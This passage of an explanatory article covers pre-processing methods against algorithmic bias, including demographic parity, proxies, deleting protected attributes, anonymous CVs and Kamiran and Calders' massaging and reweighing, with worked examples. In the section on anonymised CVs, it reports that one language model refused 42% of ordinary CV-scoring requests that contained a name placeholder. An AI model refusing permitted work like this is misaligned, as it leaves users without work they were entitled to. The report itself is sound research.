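# Pre-processing against bias: hiding protected attributes and debiasing word embeddings

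## What pre-processing is and how unfairness is measured

Pre-processing changes the data a machine-learning system learns from, to make its decisions depend less on sex, race or another characteristic on which they should not discriminate. Researchers call such a characteristic a protected attribute and write it S. Some methods alter tables of data about people by dropping columns, changing recorded outcomes, giving some records more weight than others, or shifting feature values. Others remove gender and similar attributes from word embeddings, which represent each word as a vector learned from the words it appears with. Whether, and by how much, these changes make decisions fairer depends on the measure of fairness chosen and on how the system then learns from the altered data.

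### How a classifier learns, and what it picks up

Most of this research concerns decisions with two outcomes, such as whether an employer hires an applicant or a bank grants a loan. A program that makes such decisions is called a classifier, and its developers build it from data on past cases. Each case pairs a person's features x (such as degree, work history and postcode) with a label Y, the recorded outcome. Y = + stands for the favourable outcome, the one the person would want. From these cases, a learning algorithm produces a scoring rule r(x), which turns the features into a number, and a threshold above which the decision is favourable.

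*Classification*, a chapter of Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan's textbook on fairness and machine learning, defines the ideal that classification algorithms approximate as r(x) = P(Y = + | X = x), the share of favourable labels among people with features x. If wrongly accepting someone is as bad as wrongly rejecting them, the best rule is to accept whenever this share exceeds one half. No real dataset has enough people with every combination of features to calculate these shares directly, so an algorithm has to generalise from similar cases.

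A "mistake", though, is a disagreement with the recorded label, and the label itself can be wrong. If a personnel department rejected good candidates, a learner trained on its decisions estimates the chance of being accepted by that department. Kamiran and Calders (2011), in *Data preprocessing techniques for classification without discrimination*, describe an employment bureau whose records show companies favouring white men for board-level jobs. A model fitted to those records would continue to favour them. Labels can also be wrong without any prejudice. In another of their scenarios, one interviewer in a hospital survey records anxiety more readily than the others, which makes patients in Eindhoven appear unusually anxious.

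Žliobaitė (2017), in *Fairness-aware machine learning*, lists incorrect labels and poor sampling among the causes of discrimination by algorithms. A group may make up too little of the data, or its share may change over time. For example, a firm that has mostly hired from one group has more examples of that group, so its classifier may make more errors about everyone else.

Missing features can lead to discrimination even when every label is correct. Kamiran and Calders give the example of a bank that wants to know whether an applicant's family could help with the mortgage if the applicant lost their job, which the bank cannot easily observe. If family support correlates with ethnicity, a model will predict repayment better by using ethnicity as a proxy. This is unlawful discrimination, even though the bank benefits.

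Žliobaitė adds a cause of unfairness that repairing the data would not remove. Learning algorithms usually maximise overall accuracy, regardless of how the remaining errors are distributed. If a group makes up 10% of the population, a model can be wrong about 30% of its members and lose only three percentage points of overall accuracy.

### Before, during or after training

*Bias Mitigation for Machine Learning Classifiers* (Hort, Chen and colleagues, 2022) surveys 341 publications and groups bias mitigation methods by the stage at which they act. Pre-processing changes the training data. In-processing changes the training itself, for instance by adding a penalty for unequal treatment to the quantity that the learner minimises. Post-processing adjusts the trained model's outputs without changing the model, perhaps by using a different threshold for each group. In-processing appeared in 212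 publications, pre-processing in 123 and post-processing in 56, with some publications combining stages.

The main reason to alter the data is that any learner can then use them. Kamiran and Calders compared their pre-processing methods with two methods from 2010 that altered the learner instead. One worked only for decision trees and the other only for naive Bayes, a simple probabilistic classifier. On census data, pre-processing roughly matched the decision tree method and beat the naive Bayes method. In-processing can pursue accuracy and fairness together, which may give the best combination of the two, but it requires access to the training pipeline. Post-processing needs no retraining and works even when the model's internals are inaccessible. Critics usually object that it openly applies different standards to different groups.

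If pre-processing makes the transformed features, taken together, statistically independent of S, then any decision computed from those features alone is guaranteed to be independent of S too, however the model is later trained. This follows from the data-processing inequality, a theorem of information theory according to which no computation on a set of data can add information about something outside it.

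That is a demanding condition, and many methods do not attempt it. Changing the labels, for example, leaves the features unchanged, including proxies, which are unprotected features that carry information about S, as a postcode may for race. How much of the correction reaches the decisions then depends on the learner. Kamiran and Calders tested this with a nearest-neighbour classifier, which decides each new case from the labels of the k most similar past cases. After they corrected the training labels, raising k from 1 to 19 increased both accuracy and the remaining gap between the groups. A learner that is sensitive to individual labels passes on more of the correction than one that averages over many, so two teams can train on the same corrected data and end up with different amounts of discrimination.

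Interest in the data stage has recently revived under the name "data-centric fairness". In *Data-Centric Algorithmic Fairness*, Deck, Zipperling and colleagues (2026) present it as a complement to constraints on models, which have met legal objections and resistance from practitioners. Of the 41 primary studies they reviewed, 35 reworked existing data and only six focused on acquiring new data. They also concede that it may be better to intervene earlier, for example by changing the recruitment policy that produced the records.

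### Ten job applicants

Kamiran and Calders illustrate their methods on a file small enough to check by hand. It lists ten job applicants, with the result of the selection procedure in the last column.

| No. | Sex | Ethnicity | Highest degree | Job type | Label Y |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | M | Native | High school | Board | + |
| 2 | M | Native | University | Board | + |
| 3 | M | Native | High school | Board | + |
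| 4 | M | Non-native | High school | Healthcare | + |
| 5 | M | Non-native | University | Healthcare | − |
| 6 | F | Non-native | University | Education | − |
| 7 | F | Native | High school | Education | − |
| 8 | F | Native | None | Healthcare | + |
| 9 | F | Non-native | University | Education | − |
| 10 | F | Native | High school | Board | + |

The employers accepted four of the five men and two of the five women. The base rate of a group is the share of its members whose recorded label is the favourable one, so the base rates are 80% and 40%, and the gap between them is

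P(Y = + | S = M) − P(Y = + | S = F) = 4/5 − 2/5 = 40 percentage points.

Kamiran and Calders call this difference the discrimination in the dataset. The table also contains an obvious proxy for sex. Guessing "woman" for each education applicant and "man" for the rest would be right eight times out of ten, so deleting only the sex column would do little to hide an applicant's sex.

The table also shows that a gap reveals little about its cause. The employers accepted all four board applicants and rejected all three education applicants; in healthcare they accepted the only woman and one of the two men. Women did no worse than men within any job type, so someone could argue that job type explains the whole difference. Kamiran and Calders accept that some differences are legitimate when another attribute accounts for them, such as a driver's past accidents in car insurance, but they left that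 refinement to later work. *Classification* warns against taking this reasoning too far, because an employer can discriminate through the explaining attribute itself, for example by demanding a level of education that the job does not need and that one group less often has. Ten rows are too few to show whether job type legitimately explains the gap or was itself a means of discrimination.

### Three measures of unfairness

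The same subtraction works on a classifier's decisions, written Ŷ, in place of the recorded labels. Demographic parity holds when the difference is zero, that is, when every group receives the favourable decision at the same rate:

P(Ŷ = + | S = a) = P(Ŷ = + | S = b) for all groups a and b.

The disparate-impact ratio compares the same two rates by division. With the less favoured group on top, it is

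P(Ŷ = + | S = disadvantaged) / P(Ŷ = + | S = advantaged).

A common benchmark is that the ratio should be at least 0.8. A classifier that copied the labels of the ten applicants would score 0.4/0.8 = 0.5 and fail. The difference and the ratio can give quite different impressions when favourable decisions are rare. For example, acceptance rates of 4% and 2% are only two points apart, but their ratio is also 0.5. The benchmark comes from hiring guidelines that the US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission adopted in the 1970s. The commission has moved to rescind its guidance on disparate impact and has sent the proposal to the White House for review, according to Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance*. Researchers still widely use the 0.8 benchmark.

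Parity requires only that a classifier accept the same share of each group. A company could satisfy it by choosing carefully among the men and picking the same share of women at random. The women it hired would then do worse on average than the men, and the company's selection method would have caused their poor track record.

Equalized odds avoids this by comparing people whose recorded labels are the same. It consists of two equations:

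P(Ŷ = + | Y = +, S = a) = P(Ŷ = + | Y = +, S = b)

P(Ŷ = + | Y = −, S = a) = P(Ŷ = + | Y = −, S = b)

The first line contains the true-positive rates, the shares of people with a favourable label whom the classifier accepts. The second contains the false-positive rates, the shares of people with an unfavourable label whom it accepts. Some researchers require only the first equation and call it equality of opportunity. The weakness of equalized odds is that it assumes that the labels are correct. A classifier that reproduced the ten applicants' labels without error would have a true-positive rate of 100% and a false-positive rate of 0% for both sexes. It would satisfy equalized odds and keep the full gap of 40 points, even if the labels came from prejudiced employers.

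### Why parity and equalized odds conflict

Suppose equalized odds holds, with true-positive rate t and false-positive rate f in both groups. A group with base rate p then receives favourable decisions at the rate tp + f(1 − p), so for two groups with base rates p₁ and p₂, these rates differ by (t − f)(p₁ − p₂). This difference is zero only if the base rates are equal or t = f. If t = f, the classifier is useless because it accepts people with good and bad labels equally often.

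With the applicants' base rates of 80% and 40%, t = 0.9 and f = 0.2, the classifier would accept 76% of men and 48% of women, a gap of 28 points. Forcing equal acceptance rates moves the unfairness to the true-positive rates. Accepting three men and three women, favourable labels first, means rejecting one man labelled + and accepting one woman labelled −. The true-positive rate is then 75% for men and 100% for women.

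Whoever pre-processes data has to decide whether the recorded difference in base rates is an artefact of prejudice or a real difference in the outcome that matters, because the data alone don't show which. If it is an artefact, parity is a reasonable target, and losing accuracy against the old labels is not a great concern, since some of those labels were wrong. If the difference is real, parity requires errors that fall unequally on the groups.

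### The COMPAS and Adult data

One of the field's standard datasets came from a public dispute over a conflict of this kind. COMPAS is a commercial score, from 1 to 10, that some American courts use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* describes how journalists obtained the scores of people assessed in Broward County, Florida, in 2013 and 2014 and matched the scores with later criminal records. *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019) describes the investigation as one of the events that drew researchers to algorithmic fairness.

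The favourable decision is a low score, and the favourable label is no new arrest within two years. ProPublica's tables, which cover 7,214 defendants, imply base rates for the favourable label of 49% for Black and 61% for white defendants. Among defendants without a new arrest, 45% of Black defendants had received a medium or high score, against 23% of white defendants, which clearly violates equalized odds. But a medium or high score predicted a new arrest about equally well for both groups: 63% of Black and 59% of white defendants with such a score were arrested again. This is close to calibration by group, which requires a given score to mean the same risk for every group. Benger and Ligett note in *Mapping the Tradeoffs and Limitations of Algorithmic Fairness* that equalized odds and calibration by group are incompatible except in trivial cases. The label may also be biased, because it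 records arrests rather than offences and so reflects any unevenness in policing.

The other standard test is the Adult census income dataset, which describes 48,842 people by attributes such as age, education, occupation, race and sex. The task is to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year. In Kamiran and Calders' version, the share of men with a high income is 19.45 percentage points higher than the share of women. In *Retiring Adult*, Ding, Hardt and colleagues (2021) traced the data to the 1994 US Current Population Survey and counted more than 300 fairness papers that used the dataset.

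They also found a flaw in the dataset's $50,000 income threshold that affects how one should read those papers. In 1994 that income was at the 76th percentile for the whole country, but at the 88th for Black people and the 89th for women. Nearly all women in the dataset therefore have the unfavourable label, and a classifier can be accurate for women by rejecting almost all of them. An ordinary logistic regression classified 92.7% of women correctly, compared with 85% of people overall. When Ding and colleagues rebuilt the data with other thresholds, the results of fairness methods changed. Achieving demographic parity reduced accuracy considerably more near $25,000, close to the median income, than near $50,000. They published larger replacement datasets from the American Community Survey, including an income task with about 1.6 million people for 2018 alone, and found that the effect of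 the same fairness method varied greatly between US states.

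## Deleting the protected attribute

The simplest pre-processing method is to delete the column that records the protected attribute. Researchers call this fairness through unawareness. A classifier without access to sex has to treat two applicants who differ only in sex alike. This does not guarantee equal acceptance rates or equal error rates, because the remaining features may still carry information about sex.

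The ten job applicants from the previous section show how little deletion can achieve. Any two applicants with the same ethnicity, degree and job type also have the same label. A classifier can therefore reproduce all ten labels without the sex column, which leaves the gap between men and women at 40 percentage points.

An extension of the method also drops the features most correlated with the attribute, which here would be job type. With only ethnicity and degree left, the most accurate rule rejects non-native university graduates and accepts everyone else. It gets nine of the ten labels right and halves the gap between men and women to 20 points. But it accepts all six native applicants and only one of the four non-native applicants, which widens the gap between those two groups from 58 to 75 points. Ten rows are too few to draw conclusions about real hiring, but this example shows that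 hiding one attribute can make a classifier rely more on another.

### How the weight moves to a proxy

Suppose interviewers rate 100 men and 100 women. They double each applicant's test score and then, out of prejudice, subtract 10 points if the applicant is a woman. Eighty of the women and 20 of the men have worked part-time, which the interviewers ignore. Test scores have the same distribution among men and women, whether or not they have worked part-time.

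A linear regression predicts the rating as a constant plus a weighted sum of the features. With all three features it recovers the interviewers' rule exactly. Without the sex column, it gives part-time work a weight that this feature never had in the interviewers' rule:

| | With sex | Without sex |
|---|---|---|
| Constant | 0 | −2 |
| Weight of test score | 2 | 2 |
| Weight of being a woman | −10 | (deleted) |
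| Weight of part-time work | 0 | −6 |
| Gap between men's and women's average predictions | 10 | 3.6 |

Of the 100 people who have worked part-time, 80 are women, so ratings in this group average 0.8 × 10 = 8 points below what the test scores alone would earn. Among the other 100 people, 20 are women, and the average shortfall is 2 points. The regression attributes the 6-point difference to part-time work, which gives the −6. Women then lose 0.8 × 8 + 0.2 × 2 = 6.8 points on average and men lose 3.2, which leaves a gap of 3.6. A man who has worked part-time now loses 8 points because of the interviewers' prejudice against women.

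With a single proxy, deletion removes almost two thirds of the gap, but real datasets usually contain several proxies. In this set-up, the share of the gap that remains equals R², the share of the variation in sex that a linear regression on the remaining features can explain. For part-time work alone, R² is 0.36. With five such features, each true of 80 women and 20 men and unrelated to one another within each sex, R² rises to 0.74, so 7.4 of the original 10 points remain. Someone guessing sex from any one of the five alone would still be wrong a fifth of the time.

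### Deletion on four datasets

Kamiran and Calders measured the effect of deleting the protected attribute on four real datasets. They trained a decision tree, a model that sorts cases by a series of questions about their features, once with the attribute and once without it. The figures are the differences between the two groups' rates of favourable decisions, in percentage points.

| Dataset | With the attribute | Without it |
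|---|---|---|
| German credit | 11.09 | 9.32 |
| Census income (Adult) | 16.48 | 16.65 |
| Communities and Crimes | 40.14 | 38.07 |
| Dutch census, 2001 | 34.91 | 17.92 |

They call the persistence of the gap the redlining effect, after the American lenders who refused loans in certain neighbourhoods and so excluded Black applicants without asking about race. Deletion barely changed the gap on three of the datasets, and on census income the gap even rose slightly. On the Dutch data it fell by about half.

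Kamiran and Calders don't explain why the datasets differ, but their descriptions of the data suggest a reason. The census income data include a relationship column with values such as "husband" and "wife", which reveal the sex of many married people. Deleting the sex column therefore makes little difference to a tree that can split on the relationship column. The Dutch data, in which the task is to predict whether someone has a prestigious occupation, contain attributes such as household size, education and marital status. None of these reveals sex so directly, so the tree probably relied more on the sex column. In Communities and Crimes, the protected attribute is whether the Black share of a community's population exceeds a threshold, and the tree had many substitutes for it among the 122 features that describe each community.

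Kamiran and Calders also tried the extended method, removing the most correlated attributes one after another. The gap shrank further, but accuracy also fell. Almost all combinations of a learner with one of their other methods, such as reweighing the training examples, achieved a better balance between the gap and accuracy. A feature that correlates with sex often predicts the label for other reasons as well, and deleting the feature discards that information too. Ranking features by their individual correlation with sex can also miss weak proxies that together reveal it.

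### Names and pronouns in biographies

A text has no column for sex, so someone must first decide which words to treat as the protected attribute. *Bias in Bios* (De-Arteaga, Romanov and colleagues, 2019) tested the obvious choice, names and pronouns, on 397,340 English-language biographies from the web. Each began with a sentence stating the person's occupation, one of 28, and the task was to predict it from the rest of the text. For the "scrubbed" version, the researchers deleted the person's first name, pronouns such as "she" and "his", and the titles Mr, Mrs and Ms.

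They trained three kinds of classifier. One recorded only which words occurred, one averaged the words' embedding vectors, and one was a recurrent neural network, which reads the words in sequence. They compared the true-positive rates for women and men in each occupation.

With names and pronouns left in, the word-occurrence classifier recognised 71% of male surgeons and 54.5% of female surgeons. Women made up 14.6% of the surgeons in the test data but only 11.6% of those correctly identified, so a recruiter who used the classifier to find surgeons would see a field even more male than it really is. Across occupations, the smaller the share of women, the worse the classifier did at recognising them compared with men. The correlation between the share of women and the gap in true-positive rates was 0.85.

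Scrubbing narrowed the gaps while overall accuracy stayed roughly the same. But large gaps remained in some occupations, and the correlation fell only to 0.74 for the word-occurrence classifier. For the other two classifiers, it fell from 0.86 to 0.71 and from 0.82 to 0.74.

To measure how much gender information remained, De-Arteaga and colleagues trained new classifiers to predict gender from scrubbed biographies. They used equal numbers of men and women from each of 21 occupations, so that occupation could not reveal gender. The word-occurrence classifier was right 65.5% of the time and the neural network 68.2%, against 50% for guessing. The network gave the most weight to "women", "husband", "mother", "woman" and "female", none of which was on the deletion list. In the occupation task, the network trained on scrubbed text put more weight on "women" than the one trained on full text, much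 as the regression shifted weight to part-time work. Adding these five words to the list would not have solved the problem, because so many words correlated with gender that the researchers considered it infeasible to delete them all.

In their appendix, they report that the network trained on scrubbed text put heavy weight on "she" when given full biographies, even though the word was missing from its training examples. They attribute this to the word embeddings, which came from other text and already related "she" to words in those examples. Anyone who scrubs the training data therefore also has to scrub the texts that the system later processes.

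### Anonymised CVs and language models

Large language models can assess a CV without any training on past hiring decisions, so only the CV or the instructions that accompany it can be altered. Hoffstedde, Hirota and colleagues (2026) compared these two options in *Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions*. They gave five models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-4o, 60 Japanese-format CVs, each under 12 male and 12 female names. On a ten-point scale, the same CV scored 0.16 points higher on average with a woman's name. Telling the models to disregard name and gender made no significant difference. Replacing the name with a placeholder removed nearly the whole effect in four of the models. The fifth, GPT-4o, refused 42% of the requests that contained the placeholder.

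Deletion was bound to work in this experiment because the name was the only difference between the "male" and "female" versions. Real CVs differ in other ways. In *Small Changes, Big Impact*, Tan, Khoo and colleagues (2026) tested the effect of removing the name while other clues remain. They wrote 100 CVs for jobs in Singapore and made 40 variants of each, with the same qualifications but different languages, activities, volunteering and hobbies. These details suggested a man or a woman of Chinese, Malay, Indian or Caucasian background.

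Language models identified both attributes with high accuracy, with F1 scores (a measure of classification accuracy on which 1 is perfect) of at least 0.925 for ethnicity and 0.911 for gender. Tan and colleagues then removed the clues step by step for one model, Gemini 3 Flash. Identifying ethnicity depended almost entirely on the languages listed, and without them the score fell from 0.97 to 0.13. Identifying gender relied on several clues together. The score was 0.47 with languages alone, 0.77 once activities were added, 0.86 with volunteering and 0.98 with hobbies.

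The clues also affected decisions. When 18 models compared each variant with a version that had no such details, the win rates of the most and least favoured groups differed by 6.5 percentage points on average. Chinese men won most often, and Indian candidates ranked lowest. Details such as a robotics club could also indicate skills, but Tan and colleagues also tested variants that differed only in the stated language, for jobs that required no particular one. The Chinese-associated version won most often in all four models tested. They deliberately chose stereotyped details, however, so their results show how models can respond to strong clues but don't measure how much discrimination occurs in practice.

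Names may matter less than how candidates express themselves. *Invisible Filters* (2025) reports that names suggesting a particular region or caste had no significant effect on how four models scored Indian interview transcripts. But according to Tan and colleagues' summary, the study also found a bias against Indian transcripts compared with British ones and linked it to linguistic features. Removing names would not correct that kind of bias.

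Language models can also add gender clues to a CV that had none. In *Fairness Beyond Anonymization*, Leininger, Veit and colleagues (2026) had models write German CVs from 30 anonymous applicant profiles, each paired with 40 names. They then removed the personal details and neutralised gendered job titles. A simple word-based classifier could still tell whether a CV was written for a man's or a woman's name, with an accuracy of 88% for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, 83% for GPT-4o mini and 67% for the 8-billion-parameter version of Qwen 3. Much of the signal came from *Fachkraft*, a gender-neutral word for a specialist, which the models used more often for women. The CVs showed almost no trace of whether the name was German or Turkish. Since each profile stayed the same across names, the differences came from the name in the prompt, and applicants could avoid them by leaving their name out when they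 ask for a draft. Leininger and colleagues did not test whether the differences affect hiring decisions.

### Anonymous applications to human recruiters

Before language models read CVs, employers tried anonymous applications with human recruiters, and the results varied. Parts of the local administration in Gothenburg, Sweden, adopted them. *Do anonymous job application procedures level the playing field?* (Åslund and Nordström Skans, 2007) compared changes in outcomes there with changes elsewhere, controlling for qualifications. Anonymity raised the chances of an interview for women and for people of non-Western origin. Women also received more job offers, but applicants of non-Western origin did not.

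A likely explanation is that an interview reveals what the application concealed. IZA World of Labor's *Anonymous job applications and hiring discrimination* warns that anonymity may only postpone discrimination to that stage. Eurofound points out that the Swedish estimates are too uncertain for firm conclusions about a backlash at the interview. Sibbmark, a researcher at the Swedish labour-market institute IFAU, found that most of the Gothenburg managers who had recruited using anonymous applications disliked the procedure.

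In a French trial, anonymous CVs hurt the minority candidates they were meant to help. A 2006 law required anonymous applications, but the government never enforced it and instead launched a voluntary trial through the public employment service in 2009. Behaghel, Crépon and Le Barbanchon (2015), in *Unintended Effects of Anonymous Résumés*, randomly assigned participating firms to receive either ordinary CVs or CVs without names and other personal details. According to *Discrimination in Hiring and Anonymous CVs in France*, a summary by J-PAL, a research network that specialises in randomised trials, these details included address, sex, nationality, age and photograph. The study's minority candidates were people who were born abroad, had immigrant parents or lived in deprived neighbourhoods, according to J-PAL's *Unintended effects of anonymous resumes*.

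With ordinary CVs, the interview rate of minority candidates was 2.4 percentage points below that of other candidates, but with anonymous CVs it was 13 points below. The gap in hiring widened by 3.7 points. The total number of interviews did not change, so other candidates gained the interviews that minority candidates lost. The Connexion's *Anonymous CVs don't work* reports that a minority candidate's chance of an interview fell from one in 10 to one in 22, while other candidates' chances rose from one in eight to one in six.

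Behaghel and colleagues offer two explanations. First, the firms had volunteered. About 62% of those invited took part, and with ordinary CVs they interviewed and hired more minority candidates than the firms that declined. Anonymity can't do much good at a firm that does not discriminate against minorities. The experiment is therefore weak evidence of what compulsory anonymity would do at firms that do discriminate, where the benefits should be greatest. Second, anonymity removed context that had helped minority applicants. Participating firms had attached less importance to an interrupted work history when the applicant belonged to a minority, presumably because they knew how hard it was for such applicants to find work. Once the CV was anonymous, an interruption counted in full. The government abandoned the policy in 2015.

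Anonymity may also change who applies. In an online experiment reported in *Discrimination, Rejection, and Willingness to Apply* (Boring, Coffman and colleagues, 2025), participants played recruiters and candidates for a coding task. Hiding gender and age encouraged more people who did not fit the stereotype for the job to apply. Studies that start from a fixed pool of applicants cannot detect this benefit.

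### Whether to keep the attribute

The second French explanation is an example of a general argument against blindness, which is that the same record can mean different things for members of different groups. Suppose that a college wants to admit the students who will earn the best grades. Applicants from a disadvantaged group have had less coaching for the entrance test, and they later do as well as other students who scored 10 points higher. An applicant from this group who scored 70 is then a better prospect than an applicant from outside it who scored 75. A college that knows the applicants' groups can admit the better prospect, but a blind college admits the applicant with the higher score, which lowers the average quality of its intake and keeps out the disadvantaged applicant.

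This argument depends on what the label measures. Later grades measure roughly what the college cares about, but the interviewers' ratings in the regression example reflect prejudice against women. A model that used sex to predict those ratings would subtract the full 10 points from every woman.

Even then, deleting the column before training can be a mistake. If the regression includes sex, it assigns the whole penalty to sex and none to part-time work. The developer can then enter the same value for sex for every applicant when making decisions. The predictions then depend only on test scores and the gap disappears, whereas deleting the column before training left a gap of 3.6 points. The gap disappears completely only because the example has a fixed penalty and equally distributed test scores, but the example shows that keeping an attribute during training can help remove its influence.

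Kamiran and Calders also use the protected attribute in training but not for decisions. They consider it contradictory to base a decision on sex in order to make decisions independent of sex, and they warn that the decision-maker may be legally accountable for such "reverse discrimination". They acknowledge that this restriction rules out the best achievable combinations of accuracy and equal acceptance rates, which their theoretical analysis shows require treating the groups differently at the moment of decision.

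The argument for deletion is that a classifier cannot directly use a column it never receives, and an auditor can confirm this from a list of the inputs without understanding the model. Softer measures lack this guarantee. In Hoffstedde and colleagues' experiment, the models kept using the name after being told to ignore it, but could not use it when it was missing. In some settings the law also forbids using the attribute. However, auditors need a record of who belongs to which group to check whether decisions still differ between groups, so an organisation has to keep the attribute somewhere even if its classifier never receives it.

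## Relabelling, reweighing and resampling training examples

Deleting the sex column leaves any prejudice in the labels intact. Kamiran and Calders tested three ways to correct for it. Massaging changes some labels, reweighing gives some records more influence than others, and sampling duplicates some records and removes others. All three produce training data in which women and men have the same base rate.

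### Massaging

Massaging changes the labels of some rejected women to + and the labels of the same number of accepted men to −, so the total number of favourable labels stays the same. Take a file of n people, of whom n_b belong to the disadvantaged group and n_w to the advantaged group. M changes in each group narrow the gap by M/n_b + M/n_w. Setting this sum equal to the original gap gives

M = gap × n_b × n_w / n.

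For the ten job applicants, M = 0.4 × 5 × 5 / 10 = 1. For the full Adult dataset, the formula gives about 2,100 changes for each sex, which together affect 8.6% of the records.

Kamiran and Calders decide whose labels to change by training an ordinary classifier on the original data and using it to score each person's chance of a favourable label. They pick the rejected women with the highest scores and the accepted men with the lowest. In the example, a naive Bayes classifier scores applicant 7 at 40% and the other two rejected women at 2% each. The accepted man with the lowest score is applicant 4, at 69%. Changing these two labels leaves three of the five men and three of the five women with a favourable label, which reduces the gap to zero.

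The scores are least certain for borderline cases, so changing their labels should reduce accuracy the least. Prejudice is also most likely to have changed the outcome in these cases, because it rarely does so for people far above or below the threshold. If prejudice lowered every woman's chances equally, the selection would still work, since it compares women only with other women. But if employers had been especially hard on mothers, for example, mothers would get low scores and massaging would not select them for relabelling.

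### Reweighing

After massaging, the file contains outcomes that never happened. Reweighing keeps every record intact and gives each person with sex s and label y the weight

W(s, y) = P(S = s) × P(Y = y) / P(S = s, Y = y).

The numerator is the share of people who would have this combination if sex and label were independent, and the denominator is the share who actually have it. Half the applicants are women and 60% of applicants have a favourable label, so 30% would be accepted women if sex and label were independent. The actual share is 20%, which gives accepted women a weight of 0.3/0.2 = 1.5. The same calculation gives 0.67 for rejected women, 0.75 for accepted men and 2 for the one rejected man.

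The two accepted women now count as three people and the three rejected women as two. The four accepted men count as three and the rejected man as two. Women and men therefore both have a base rate of 60%, and the gap is again zero.

During training, the learner multiplies each example's count, or the penalty for misclassifying it, by the weight. Applicant 5, the only rejected man, carries a fifth of the total weight, so anything unusual about him has a large effect on the model. The same can happen in a large dataset if one combination of group and label is rare.

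### Uniform and preferential sampling

Some learning algorithms cannot use weights. For these, Kamiran and Calders build a new training set with the group sizes that the weights imply. In this example, the new set has three accepted women, two rejected women, three accepted men and two rejected men. Uniform sampling draws the required number from each group at random, with replacement.

Preferential sampling also uses the scores to find borderline cases. It removes the accepted man with the lowest score and the rejected woman with the highest, then duplicates the accepted woman with the lowest score and the only rejected man. The table shows what each method does to the ten applicants.

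| No. | Sex | Original label | Score | Label after massaging | Weight | Copies after preferential sampling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | M | + | 98% | + | 0.75 | 1 |
| 2 | M | + | 89% | + | 0.75 | 1 |
| 3 | M | + | 98% | + | 0.75 | 1 |
| 4 | M | + | 69% | − | 0.75 | 0 |
| 5 | M | − | 30% | − | 2 | 2 |
| 6 | F | − | 2% | − | 0.67 | 1 |
| 7 | F | − | 40% | + | 0.67 | 0 |
| 8 | F | + | 76% | + | 1.5 | 2 |
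| 9 | F | − | 2% | − | 0.67 | 1 |
| 10 | F | + | 93% | + | 1.5 | 1 |

Balancing the file by sex makes it less balanced by ethnicity. Applicant 4 was the only non-native applicant with a favourable label, and applicant 7 was the only native applicant without one. After either massaging or preferential sampling, every native applicant is labelled + and every non-native applicant is labelled −, so the ethnic gap grows from 58 to 100 percentage points. Reweighing increases it to 70.

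### Results on the Adult data

Kamiran and Calders altered only the training data and tested every classifier on original records, so accuracy here means agreement with the original labels.

Preferential sampling reduced the gap in a decision tree's predictions from 16.48% to 3.32%, and the tree's accuracy fell from 86.05% to 84.3%. The tree could use sex when making these predictions. In a separate experiment, classifiers could not use sex when making predictions, and preferential sampling reduced the gap of a nearest-neighbour classifier with k = 7 from 17.93% to 0.11%. Kamiran and Calders report that the two experiments produced very similar results overall.

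The tree lost 1.75 points of accuracy, which is nearly a fifth of its advantage over a rule that rejects everyone, since that rule would be right about 76% of the time on Adult. Still, a perfect classifier would have lost much more. Kamiran and Calders prove that if the number of favourable decisions stays fixed, a perfect classifier loses 2 × n_b × n_w / n² points of accuracy for each point taken off its gap. On Adult this is 0.44, so matching the tree's 13-point reduction would lower a perfect classifier's accuracy by almost six points. A real classifier loses less because it is already wrong about many borderline people, and reversing an uncertain decision sometimes corrects it.

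### Why balanced data can give unbalanced predictions

A base rate is an average over a whole group, but a classifier predicts from individual features. Suppose a classifier uses only job type and gives each applicant the most common label for their job type. Trained on the original data, it accepts board and healthcare applicants and rejects education applicants, so it accepts all five men and two of the five women. Reweighing does not change these predictions, because the two favourable labels in healthcare now have a total weight of 2.25, against 2 for the unfavourable one. The gap between men's and women's acceptance rates is still 60 points in the predictions, even though it is zero in the weighted data. Massaging leaves healthcare with mostly unfavourable labels, so the classifier accepts only board applicants and the gap falls to 40 points.

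Reweighing may not remove the gap even if the learner sees sex and estimates every probability exactly. It multiplies the learner's odds of a favourable label by W(s, +)/W(s, −), which is 2.25 for every woman among the applicants and 0.375 for every man, so a woman whose chance was 40% moves to 60%. This factor offsets the difference between the groups' base rates, which can be smaller than the difference between a man and a woman with the same features.

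Ionescu, Hernandez and colleagues (2026), in *Reweighting is not Harmless*, measured the effect in 3,000 rounds of simulation. The classifiers predicted an event such as an illness and could use group membership. In one set-up, the minority made up 20% of the population and had a true event rate of 13.5%, against 10% for the majority. Among people with the same features, belonging to the minority added 0.7 to the log-odds (the logarithm of the odds) of the event. The two base rates differ by only 0.34 on this scale, so reweighing removes about half of the 0.7. The gap in positive predictions from logistic regression fell accordingly, from 4.1 to 2.1 points.

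Most of the harm also fell on the minority. Reweighing moves each group's base rate towards the overall rate, which is close to the majority's, so the minority's rate moves further. The share of the minority's true cases that the model missed rose from 30.7% to 36.8%, or about 82 more missed cases per 10,000 members. This increase accounted for about three quarters of the reduction in the gap between the groups' miss rates. Overall accuracy changed by less than 0.1 points, so a developer who checked only accuracy and the gap between groups would not have noticed the additional missed cases.

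Reweighing raised the minority's miss rate by between 3.9 and 6.2 points, depending on which of six types of classifier was used. A decision tree had almost equal miss rates before reweighing and a gap of 4.3 points afterwards. The labels in these simulations were correct by design. If doctors had failed to record many of the minority's cases, its recorded rate could have been lower than the majority's. Reweighing would then have raised the minority's predicted risk and found more of those cases.

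### When a legitimate feature explains part of the gap

Massaging, reweighing and sampling all aim to remove the whole gap. Žliobaitė, Kamiran and Calders (2011), in *Handling Conditional Discrimination*, argue that this overcorrects when a legitimate feature explains part of the gap. In their example, 1,000 women and 1,000 men apply to a university with two programmes. Medicine is harder to get into and attracts most of the women, and both programmes favour men.

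| | Medicine, women | Medicine, men | Computer science, women | Computer science, men |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 800 | 200 | 200 | 800 |
| Acceptance rate | 15% | 25% | 35% | 45% |
| Estimated rate without prejudice | 20% | 20% | 40% | 40% |
| Labels to change | 40 to + | 10 to − | 10 to + | 40 to − |

Overall, the university accepts 41% of men and 19% of women, a gap of 22 points. To find the part that the choice of programme explains, Žliobaitė and colleagues estimate the rate P*(+ | e) at which each programme e would accept both sexes without prejudice. They take the midpoint of the men's and women's rates, on the assumption that prejudice helps about as large a share of men as it harms of women. The explained part is then

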